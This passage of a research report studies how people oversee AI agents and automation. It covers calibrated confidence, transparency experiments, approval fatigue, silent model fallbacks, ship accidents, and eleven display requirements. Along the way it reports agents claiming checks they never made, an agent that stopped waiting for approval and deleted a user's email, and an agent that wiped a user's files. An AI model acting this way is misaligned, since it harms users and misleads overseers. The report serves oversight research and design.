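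A different model is not necessarily a more sceptical judge. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% but GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. According to Queen and Zou, models' preference for their own output is one of the few effects that have grown stronger in newer models.

However, AI judges have become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors AI models could find in policy research papers. The best result rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. These figures do not count false alarms, and a judge that finds errors in a paper may still miss experiments that the paper leaves out.

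Another approach is to run the same task several times and see how often the answers agree. Li and colleagues compared this with final confidence, using eight attempts per question and two models. Agreement was usually slightly less informative than final confidence, although one version did better on a set of expert-level exam questions. It also takes eight times as much computation. The approach suits questions with short answers better than programming, where two correct solutions can look different. It doesn't suit tasks the agent should do only once, such as deleting email. Attempts by the same model can also share a mistake, as the two matching positions did on the Royal Majesty.

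Tests that the agent did not write are usually better evidence than any of these estimates, because they check the result directly. An agent's own tests will probably repeat any misunderstanding it has about what the program should do. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the software behind the PHP programming language, both recognized that the work had gone badly, yet rated it at around 70%. On the hidden tests, one scored 7% and the other 14.5%. Good tests take time to write, cover only what their author thought of, and do not exist for many kinds of work, such as a memo recommending a supplier. But the other methods also need some similar check, because correcting an agent's confidence requires knowing which of its past tasks succeeded.

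### When to show a number

A percentage is worth showing when it comes from enough similar tasks, done with the same model and tools, and someone other than the agent has checked the results. If 8 out of 10 tasks succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. For a short record, "8 of 10 similar tasks succeeded" is better than "80%", because the reader can see how little evidence there is.

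"Unknown" is better when no such record exists, for example because the kind of task is new or because the agent has switched to a fallback model that nobody has tested on this work. It should look different from a low percentage, which means that failure is likely. However, new models arrive so often that the display could show "unknown" most of the time, and people may stop noticing it. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the fallback model on the same tasks in advance, so that the display has a figure to show when that model takes over.

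An agent's stated confidence can still help an overseer decide what to check first, even if the percentage can't be taken literally. Li and colleagues treated any confidence below 90% as a warning. Halfway through a run, the warning added little, since 64% of the runs with a warning went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of a run, 88% of the warnings were correct. An overseer with twenty finished research reports could therefore start with those the agent was least confident in, but would still have to check some of the others, because about a quarter of the failures came with no warning.

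## Experiments on showing people what automation is doing

Information on a screen, such as a confidence figure, helps an overseer only if they read it and act on it. Many experiments have tested whether people supervise automation better when they can see more of what it is doing. They often do when the automation proposes a plan and the person has to judge it. There is much less evidence that a fuller display helps people notice an unexpected change, which was the problem on the ships. People supervising AI agents also approve many harmful actions that the screen describes plainly.

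### Automated collision avoidance at sea

In this research, transparency means showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers mostly measure its effect on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen.

Koen van de Merwe, of the ship classification society DNV, and colleagues studied systems that would steer a ship clear of other vessels while a navigator supervised. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describe a radar display with three layers of information:

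- The decision layer showed the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and whether it intended to give way.
- The analysis layer added the vessels that the system considered a risk and the directions in which the ship had room to manoeuvre.
- The input layer added every vessel the system had detected and the status of its sensors.

The displays show the decision first because a supervisor probably needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision before asking how it reached its plan. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes a controlled experiment on such displays with 34 navigators. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for supervising it safely.

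This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't cover the failure on the Royal Majesty. Its traffic situations included no technical failures, so it tested how well navigators understood a working system. Sensor status, which would have mattered most on that ship, was also in the last layer added. A designer who used only the first layer would show the supervisor the planned track clearly but give no sign that the position behind it was wrong.

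Other maritime studies are less favourable. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested similar layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen. However, the layers did not improve all three levels of situation awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decisions. Supervisors may find it easier to go along with a plan when it is well explained.

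Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested explanations that compared an automated system's manoeuvre with an alternative, for example by how far each would keep the ship from another vessel. Four experienced officers had to accept the system's manoeuvre or take over. They found the comparisons valuable when several vessels were involved, but the explanations could also increase their workload. The researchers suggest providing them on demand or only in certain situations. The study had too few participants to show that this design improves decisions.

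*When Transparency Fails* reports an experiment in which people did a simple ship collision avoidance task with a highly reliable but imperfect decision aid. Following the aid's advice kept ships further apart. The advice sometimes came with a confidence measure that reflected the actual difficulty of the situation, but this changed neither how often people followed the advice nor how safe their manoeuvres were. So even a well-founded confidence figure may not change what an overseer does.

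### The situation-awareness-based transparency model

Many of the experiments outside shipping use a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It divides the information that a display can give into three levels. Suppose an automated system proposes sending a drone to search an area:

1. The first level is what the system is doing or plans to do: "Send drone 2 to the northern area."
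2. The second is its reasoning: "Drone 2 is the closest with enough fuel."
3. The third is what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: "Arrival in 12 minutes, or 20 if the wind increases."

The levels correspond roughly to perceiving, understanding and predicting. The model is a way of sorting information and does not specify where to put that information on a screen or how to draw attention to it. A display could include all three levels and still use tiny letters, like the "DR" that the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked.

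The most useful review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). Of the 17 experiments it covers, eight used Chen's model and about half were military. People responded to the automation's proposals in six experiments, supervised it and could intervene in five, and only watched in the other six.

The review found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance when people judged the automation's proposals or supervised it, without a general increase in workload. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness; some found improvements and others found no effect. Only two found that transparency increased workload. But 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or members of the public, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. According to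 the review, one common questionnaire, in which people rate their own situation awareness, may also measure how confident they feel instead.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports one of the clearer successes. Participants managed several unmanned vehicles with an automated adviser that was wrong in three of every eight missions. They performed better as the adviser revealed more of its reasoning and predictions, and they took no longer to respond. The adviser made mistakes because it did not take into account outside information, such as the commander's intent, which participants could compare with its reasoning. An overseer without such information may benefit less from seeing an agent's reasoning.

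More information does not always help. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, reviewed five experiments and found only one that measured situation awareness. In that experiment, situation awareness improved when the display showed the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. Some experiments in van de Merwe's review found benefits from displays that included uncertainty, so the problem may be how much information a display contains or how it presents that information.

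### Why people miss what a display shows

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that people's attention depends on how the automation has behaved as well as on the display. Their participants did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring was the only task, people caught most of the failures. The gauges were the same throughout, so the display alone can't explain the difference.

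This effect, known as complacency, is a particular problem for fallbacks because the better a system becomes, the less reason people have to check it. Complacency is not simply laziness, since somebody with three tasks and one apparently dependable machine has good reason to check the machine less, and will usually lose nothing by it. In a simulation of a coastal ship in the Baltic, Maier, Silva-Löbling and colleagues found that autopilot and high workload each reduced the helmsman's situation awareness, and that the two effects added up. Both had their strongest effect on the helmsman's ability to predict what would happen next.

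Alarms are the usual remedy, but when a fault is rare, most of the alerts from even a good alarm can be false. Suppose software checks an agent 1,000 times, and a fault is present during ten of those checks. If the software detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it produces about 59 alerts, of which nine are real. A person who learns that roughly 85% of the alerts are false will probably start responding slowly or not at all, as the Sjoborg's crew did.

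Even accurate alerts can cause trouble when there are too many of them. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes central hospital monitors that display dozens of measurements for several patients at once. The clutter divides the staff's attention, an emergency elsewhere can take them away from the screens, and background noise can drown out critical alarms.

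Where the information appears may also matter. Van de Merwe's review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control-room operators. When displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, together with other feedback, operators responded faster to faults and detected more of them. Another experiment tested automation that ran the whole plant, with separate displays showing its past and current actions. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant than those without, and made fewer checks of their own. This experiment also used different automation, so the separate displays may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, it is good evidence that adding a display can make supervision worse.

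### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that frequent permission prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed them or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

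The 97% figure by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

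Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so asking them about every command as well would have raised the total blocked to 943. Neither caught the remaining 110, about 10%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. They might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% seems too large for that to explain fully, and the falling refusal rate is consistent with approval fatigue.

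People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are less frequent and describe the work in terms that the user can judge. But users may reject a sound plan to change a detail, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that they caught a mistake.

Prompts to approve a command are often hard to judge, even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A prompt that listed the files the command would change or delete would be easier to judge.

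Experience and caution do not reliably stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% of those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. Only a fifth of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions.

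### Fewer prompts did not mean better decisions

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, so that they give each question more attention. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The task required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

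| | User approves every action | Model chooses what to ask about | User sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model flagged ten actions for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. People should therefore have refused 70% of the prompts, compared with 39% when they saw every action. They still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, along with three that the task required.

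The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This mostly postponed the decision, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate may partly be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" blocked those actions without seeing a prompt.

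Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked. Checking a flight by phone does little harm, and nearly everyone allowed it. The session was also short and involved no real money or data. But participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so an overseer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they are stopping.

### Whether overseers catch an agent's mistakes

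People who supervise an agent have to judge its results as well as approve its actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, had a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or had a defect that made a check fail. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews for the same study, one person said that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking.

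A record of the agent's steps may not be enough to expose a hidden mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the interface showed a plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. People working with the agent still got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the agent had added only two.

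The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent had followed a reasonable process. This seriously weakens the idea that showing more reasoning makes people better supervisors, since a sensible plan can hide a mistake in carrying it out.

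For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the results are a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

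### Constant indicators, alerts and forced confirmation

The control-room experiments give some support for putting a constant indicator, such as the running model's name, next to the thing it describes, but it only helps if people look at it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched their agents in real time and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. In Wu's survey, by contrast, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. For people who only review results, a label on the finished work is probably more useful than one on a live status bar.

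Alerts triggered by a change can reach someone who isn't looking. *Looks Fine to Me* shows that a clear signal, such as a visible failure, can prompt people to look for a defect, although a failed test, unlike a switch to another model, is a sign of bad work. Another of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments suggests that an alert should give a reason. Operators rated their situation awareness higher when spoken feedback told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when it left out the reason. These were self-ratings, so they may partly reflect confidence.

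None of these AI studies switched an agent to a weaker model or wider permissions halfway through a task and measured how many people noticed. The case for labels and alerts about an agent's operating state therefore rests on accidents, experiments with other kinds of automation, and the formal test of whether a display shows enough.

Forced confirmation, which stops the agent until a person answers, has the most evidence from AI agents, and much of it is discouraging. People have to answer, but they may do so without thinking. Anthropic's and Yan's results count against relying on it for every action, though Yan's participants blocked 60% of the unrequested actions when all 18 required approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals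 may only reflect fatigue. An agent that stops asking because the user has always said yes could be learning from approvals given without thought.

Confirmation at a few chosen points is more promising. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks in the middle of a task with a single check at the end, using simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. A check partway through can stop an early mistake, such as a shopping agent's failure to replace an out-of-stock item, from spoiling the later steps. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

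Limiting what an agent can do before anyone checks may matter more than helping people correct it afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected how well they could correct those actions.

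## What the cases share, and the display requirements that follow

In every case below, the people in charge had a wrong or incomplete idea of the system's operating state.

| Case | What changed | Who or what changed it | What people could see | How and when they found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Position source, from satellites to dead reckoning | The receiver, after a cable parted | Small letters on a screen behind the bridge console | The ship ran aground after 33 hours |
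| Big Orange XVIII, 2009 | Autopilot back on | The captain, to take a phone call | A checklist with "Auto Pilot Off" wrongly ticked | Investigators worked it out after the collision |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | Steering moved to another console | A sailor, by mistake | Touchscreen signs that were easy to overlook | The wheel stopped working within about a minute, which the crew took for a breakdown |
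| Sjoborg, 2019 | Thrusters held to 10–15% of power | A protective function | Alarms about the effects, none about the limit | The ship lost position 46 minutes after the first alarm |
| Aratere, 2024: turn | The turn that "execute" would start | The ship, by passing a waypoint | The new course on the chart, at the latest once the turn began | The night master saw the turn after about a minute |
| Aratere, 2024: takeover | Conditions for taking the wheel | The operator, by replacing the steering system | No clear reason for the refusal | The button failed in an emergency, three weeks after installation |
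| Manawanui, 2024 | Autopilot on | The watchkeeper, as routine | A panel within reach | The thrusters responded when the crew switched it off, after almost 15 minutes |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Hard questions probably went to the fast model | A router fault | Little sign of which model answered | OpenAI announced it within about a day |
| Claude, 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | A routing bug | Worse answers | Users complained; the fix took 30 days |
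| Claude Code, 2026 | The harness deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | A bug | A forgetful agent | Users complained; the fix took 15 days |
| Yue's inbox, 2026 | The agent stopped waiting for approval | Probably compaction | The agent's commands in a chat | Yue saw the deletions under way |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Some answers became weaker | Anthropic, on purpose | Nothing on screen; a passage in a 319-page document | People read the document within about a day |

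These cases contain no evidence that a mode indicator revealed the change. People learned of it from its effects, such as an unresponsive wheel or a run of bad answers, or from an announcement or document. Yet some of the indicators, including the Royal Majesty's, were accurate.

The remedy depends on whether the system or a person made the change. When a receiver or a router changes something by itself, nobody knows unless there is an alert at that moment. The captain of the Big Orange had just switched the autopilot on himself, so an alert then would have been useless. He needed a reminder 11 minutes later, when he moved the handles. Displays therefore need to alert people to automatic changes, and to show a setting that people chose when they next do something that depends on it.

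Better displays can deal with faults but only partly with concealment. A provider that wants to weaken answers secretly can leave the relevant field blank or fill it with the name of the model the user selected. The requirements below assume a provider that intends to report honestly. Outside tests or disclosure rules are needed for providers that don't.

The table also includes only cases that went wrong and became public. Nobody has counted the fallbacks that crews or users noticed in time, so the cases cannot show how common silent degradation is or how much a better display would reduce it. A display also would not have helped everyone, since Matt Shumer, who lost most of his files to GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently knew that the agent had full access.

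### Eleven requirements

Developers can check most of these requirements by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching how the rest of the system responds. It complements failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers do on paper. In a 1997 letter to the International Chamber of Shipping, the NTSB wrote that such an analysis would probably have exposed the Royal Majesty's weaknesses. The NTSB expected the analysis to suggest remedies such as removing the dead-reckoning input from the satellite receiver.

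1. The harness records the operating state, and the display reads that record without going through the model.

Agents have reported checks they never made, so a model's account of itself is not enough. To test whether the display depends on that account, a developer can plant a false sentence in the model's context, such as "you are in read-only mode", and confirm that the display doesn't change. The developer should also tell the agent to edit the record and confirm that the edit fails.

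Some facts have to come from the company that runs the model. For example, each answer would need to include an identifier for the server configuration to expose a fault like Anthropic's 2025 routing bug.

2. Data carries its source and validity in a form that a receiving component cannot ignore.

The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot never read the mark. A safer message would leave the ordinary position field empty and put the estimate in a separate field. Equipment not designed to use estimates would then receive no position and raise an alarm. Similarly, a search tool that falls back to old results could return them as "saved_results" instead of "results". Designers can test this by invalidating each input in turn and watching every component that receives it. The drawback is that older components will stop working whenever the fallback takes over,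 even those that could have used the estimate safely.

3. The display shows the requested and the actual model, permissions and tools side by side.

Either value alone can mislead. If a screen shows only the selected model, the user can't see a switch, and if it shows only the running model, the user has to remember which one they selected. Permissions are harder to show because the request may exist only as a sentence, like Yue's, that the harness can't reliably turn into a setting. The harness can still show the most damaging action it allows, such as "Can delete email without asking". Seeing that, Yue might have noticed the mismatch weeks earlier, on her test inbox. Developers can test the display by making each requested value differ from the actual one and asking someone who did not set up the agent what it can do.

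4. The indicators are visible from where the overseer acts.

A system should show its operating state where its user is looking. On a ship, that is the console. For an agent, it may be the approval prompt, the chat on a phone or the finished report. The Royal Majesty clearly failed to meet this requirement, and the Manawanui probably failed too. Degani and Heymann's formal test can establish whether the information is there. Researchers can test whether people have absorbed it by interrupting them at work, blanking the screen and asking which model is running and what it is allowed to do.

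5. A change that the overseer did not make triggers an alert graded by its possible consequences.

The Sjoborg's crew had more than 20 alarms in 45 minutes and treated them all as routine. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) sorts a ship's alerts into four priorities, which also suit agents fairly well. The agent examples in the table are suggestions.

| Priority | IMO's criterion | Example for an agent |
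|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to people or the ship | An agent controlling machinery keeps running after a stop command |
| Alarm | The crew must act at once to avoid a hazard | An agent gains permission to delete files |
| Warning | Not yet hazardous, but may become so | A weaker model takes over |
| Caution | Out of the ordinary and worth knowing | A tool that the task does not use fails |

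If nobody acknowledges an alarm, its sound starts again after 30 seconds. An unacknowledged warning repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes. A caution needs no acknowledgment and disappears when the condition ends. When an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to hear an alarm, so the harness should pause the agent before any irreversible action.

The UK government's *Bridge alert management* lists tests for bridge alert equipment. They cover every priority and every change in an alert's state, and check that the sound still returns after repeated silencing. Developers can test an agent in the same way by triggering each alert and ignoring it.

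6. A check counts as independent only if no single fault can make both values wrong in the same way.

The two positions that the Royal Majesty's alarm compared were not independent, because they shared inputs. To catch this kind of flaw, testers should introduce an actual error as well as disconnect an input. If they had only disconnected the antenna while the ship was at the dock, both positions would have stayed correct and the alarm's silence would have seemed reasonable. Adding a simulated current would have shown that the alarm could not detect drift. To test an agent, they can put an outdated figure in a file it uses. A reviewing agent that reads the same file will probably approve the result. AI models are rarely fully independent when they check each other, since they may share training data and habits, but the display can at least list the inputs that both used.

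7. One action stops the agent or takes over from it, wherever the overseer is. If the system can refuse a transfer, the display gives the reason and the way to force it.

Neither the button the Aratere's crew pressed nor the messages Yue typed worked. A stop command should go to the harness, because a message to the model helps only if the model reads and obeys it. Developers should test the command at difficult moments, such as during a long operation, during compaction and while the model's service is down, and measure how long the agent continues to act after it is sent. A sudden stop can do damage, for example by leaving a database half changed. The harness may need a few seconds to finish or undo a step in progress, and should show that it is doing so.

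8. The display for a group of agents shows the widest permission and every fallback among them, and which part of the result each fallback affects.

A label that covers only the main agent can fail to show that a sub-agent has switched to a fallback. To test for this, a developer can force one of five sub-agents onto a fallback and check that the top-level display changes and that the final report marks the part that sub-agent produced.

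9. A confidence figure carries its time, model and tools, and disappears when any of them changes.

After a switch, the old figure can be badly wrong, and asking the new model may not help, as the comparison of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B showed. The display should show the figure again only when there are enough checked results for the new combination of model and tools. Switching the model or removing a tool partway through a task tests whether the display does this.

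10. The harness logs each change of mode with its time, its cause and the old and new values, in a place where the agent cannot write.

The Court of Inquiry had to infer the Manawanui's steering mode from the way its thrusters moved. Testers can check a log by giving it to someone who was not present, asking that person for the operating state at ten random moments, and comparing the answers with the states the testers had set. The log also needs a full copy of the state at regular intervals, because otherwise one missing entry could make every later answer wrong.

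11. Each upgrade comes with a list of the inputs that now produce a different behaviour.

Interislander called the Aratere's new steering system like-for-like, although the takeover button now worked only under certain conditions. After an update, Claude Code's sessions began starting in auto mode. Developers can replay the same commands on the old and new versions, from the same starting states, and compare the results. The list of changes should include every difference. This method works for a harness, but a new model may respond differently each time, so for models the list can include only measured differences, such as success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

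### A worked example: two hours, three changes

This example is invented. At 14:00, an overseer asks an agent to check 40 supplier contracts against the official company register and report any supplier that has closed. The agent may read the contracts and edit a drafts folder. The overseer then goes into a meeting, and three things happen:

- At 14:35, after 12 contracts, the register stops responding. The lookup tool falls back to a copy that is three months old.
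- At 15:05, after 22 contracts, the weaker model B replaces model A.
- At 15:20, the main agent starts a sub-agent to check contracts 31–40. It requests read access for the sub-agent, but the sub-agent inherits permission to edit drafts as well.

Each column of the table shows the state record just after an event, so the column to its left shows the state before that event. Arrows separate the requested value from the actual one.

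| Field | 14:00, start | 14:35, register lost | 15:05, model switched | 15:20, sub-agent started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A → A | A → A | A → B | Main agent: A → B; sub-agent: A → A |
| Register | Live → live | Live → old copy | Live → old copy | Both agents: live → old copy |
| Permissions | Read and edit → read and edit | No change | No change | Main agent: no change; sub-agent: read → read and edit |
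| Confidence | 46 of 50 similar checks were right | Unknown since 14:35 | Unknown since 14:35 | Unknown since 14:35 |
| Cause of change | None | Register not responding | Model A unavailable | Request by main agent |
| Alert | None | Warning | Warning | Caution |

The overseer's phone shows a one-line status instead of this table. At 14:00 the line reads "Model A, live register, can edit drafts." At 14:35 the phone adds the warning "Register not responding. Contracts 13 onwards use a copy from three months ago." At 15:05 it adds another, "Model B has replaced model A from contract 23." The sub-agent triggers no sound, but the status line changes to "2 agents, 1 on model B. Both use the old register and can edit drafts."

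Suppose the overseer misses all of this. At 16:00 the finished report opens with a note from the harness: "12 of 40 contracts checked as requested. 28 checked against an old register, 8 of them by model B." A supplier that closed last month would still look healthy in any of those 28 checks. The overseer can repeat them when the register is back and read model B's eight contracts more closely. Without the note, the agent could honestly report that it had checked all 40 contracts against the register.

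The harness let the agent continue when nobody acknowledged the warnings. This was reasonable because the overseer could repeat the work, and a pause at 14:35 would have left the agent idle for most of the meeting. If the agent had been cancelling orders from closed suppliers, the harness should have paused it.

If the register had come back at 15:40, the harness could have started using it again immediately and logged the change. The IMO navigation standards require an operator's confirmation before normal operation resumes after a fallback, but here waiting for one would only have prolonged the use of old data. Confirmation matters more when a change gives the agent wider permissions.

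### IMO's rules for ships

The IMO's 2007 standards for integrated navigation systems come closest to the eleven requirements. Under them, a system should mark data with its source and the results of its checks, and generally should not use data that fails those checks. It should give a warning when it loses data it is using, and at least a caution when it loses data it is not using. If it cannot verify some data against another source, it should give a warning and keep that data out of automatic control. A degraded condition should be clear enough for the crew to understand "the nature of the failure and its consequences", a standard that the Sjoborg's alarms fell well short of.

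The standards also call for a single action that overrides any automated function, whatever the mode or failure. The Aratere's tillers nearly provided this, but the crew used them too late. iTeh Standards' *IEC 61924-2:2021* describes an international standard for verifying data validity, failure handling and marking in these systems.

IMO went further in May 2026, when it adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. The code took effect on 1 July and applies to cargo ships, but it is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

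The code's text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) separates a degraded state from a fallback state. A ship that loses one system but can still operate within its overall limits is in a degraded state. If it can't stay within those limits, it must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. The Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning would probably have counted as degraded at first, because the ship could still have navigated safely if the officers had known about the change.

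The code's main provisions on operating state are these:

- The ship can notify its crew and remote operators both when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one.
- Designers define the actions for entering and leaving a fallback state in advance, in a form that people can test.
- Alerts cover a failure to reach a fallback state, a loss of redundancy, and a critical system that is at or near the limits of its design.
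- Only one location controls the ship at a time, and both the ship and the remote centre clearly show which.
- The override is simple, takes effect immediately and is independent of the system it overrides.
- Logs last at least 30 days and contain enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

The provision on control location directly addresses the John S. McCain's problem. The code also calls for a review of the ship's operating concept after any software change, and updates that could affect compatibility may lead to a new survey. A survey is stricter in one way than a list of changed behaviour, because an outsider checks the result, but without such a list the surveyor might not know what to look for.

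Under another provision, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design conditions. This is hard to apply to AI agents. A ship can measure the wind, the waves and its distance from a boundary, but an agent has no comparable instrument for detecting whether it handles a given kind of task well, and its stated confidence is a poor substitute. Even a ship's system can be wrong about its conditions if it relies on the input that has failed.

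The code sets goals and mostly leaves the details to designers. It calls for "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" without specifying how large an indicator should be or how soon it should appear. A careless reading of that phrase might allow an indicator with small letters in a back room, so much depends on how each flag state's surveyors apply it.

### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act concern supervision of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or migration. Most agents that write code or sort email would fall outside this category.

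In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover a system's capabilities, limitations and oversight measures. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the text as of 27 July 2026, covers the duty to design these systems for human oversight. According to the details reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers should be able to interpret the output, override it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

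None of the three articles specifically requires a display of the running model, an active fallback or the permissions in force. A regulator could argue that overseers cannot monitor a system properly without such a display, but a provider could also comply by describing the fallbacks in its instructions. That description might not help overseers notice an active fallback, since the officers of the Royal Majesty knew what DR meant and still did not notice it.

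The emphasis on awareness has a similar weakness, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still be unable to tell that a weaker model has taken over. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing these articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not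 ready in time. Those standards could still include specific rules for displays.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for models

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the records software produces about its own operation. Developers can use it to collect records from different companies' models in one format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the requested model and the model that generated the response, which an overseer needs to compare. But software must record the requested model if it is available, whereas recording the responding model is only "recommended".

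The requested model is also more prominent than the one that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming each entry after the type of operation and the requested model. If a user selects Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers, the entry's name will contain "Fable 5", and a developer has to open the entry to see which model answered, if the software has recorded it. The Royal Majesty's messages likewise kept the name of a satellite receiver after it had lost the satellite signal. Including both models in the entry's name whenever they differ would be an easy improvement.

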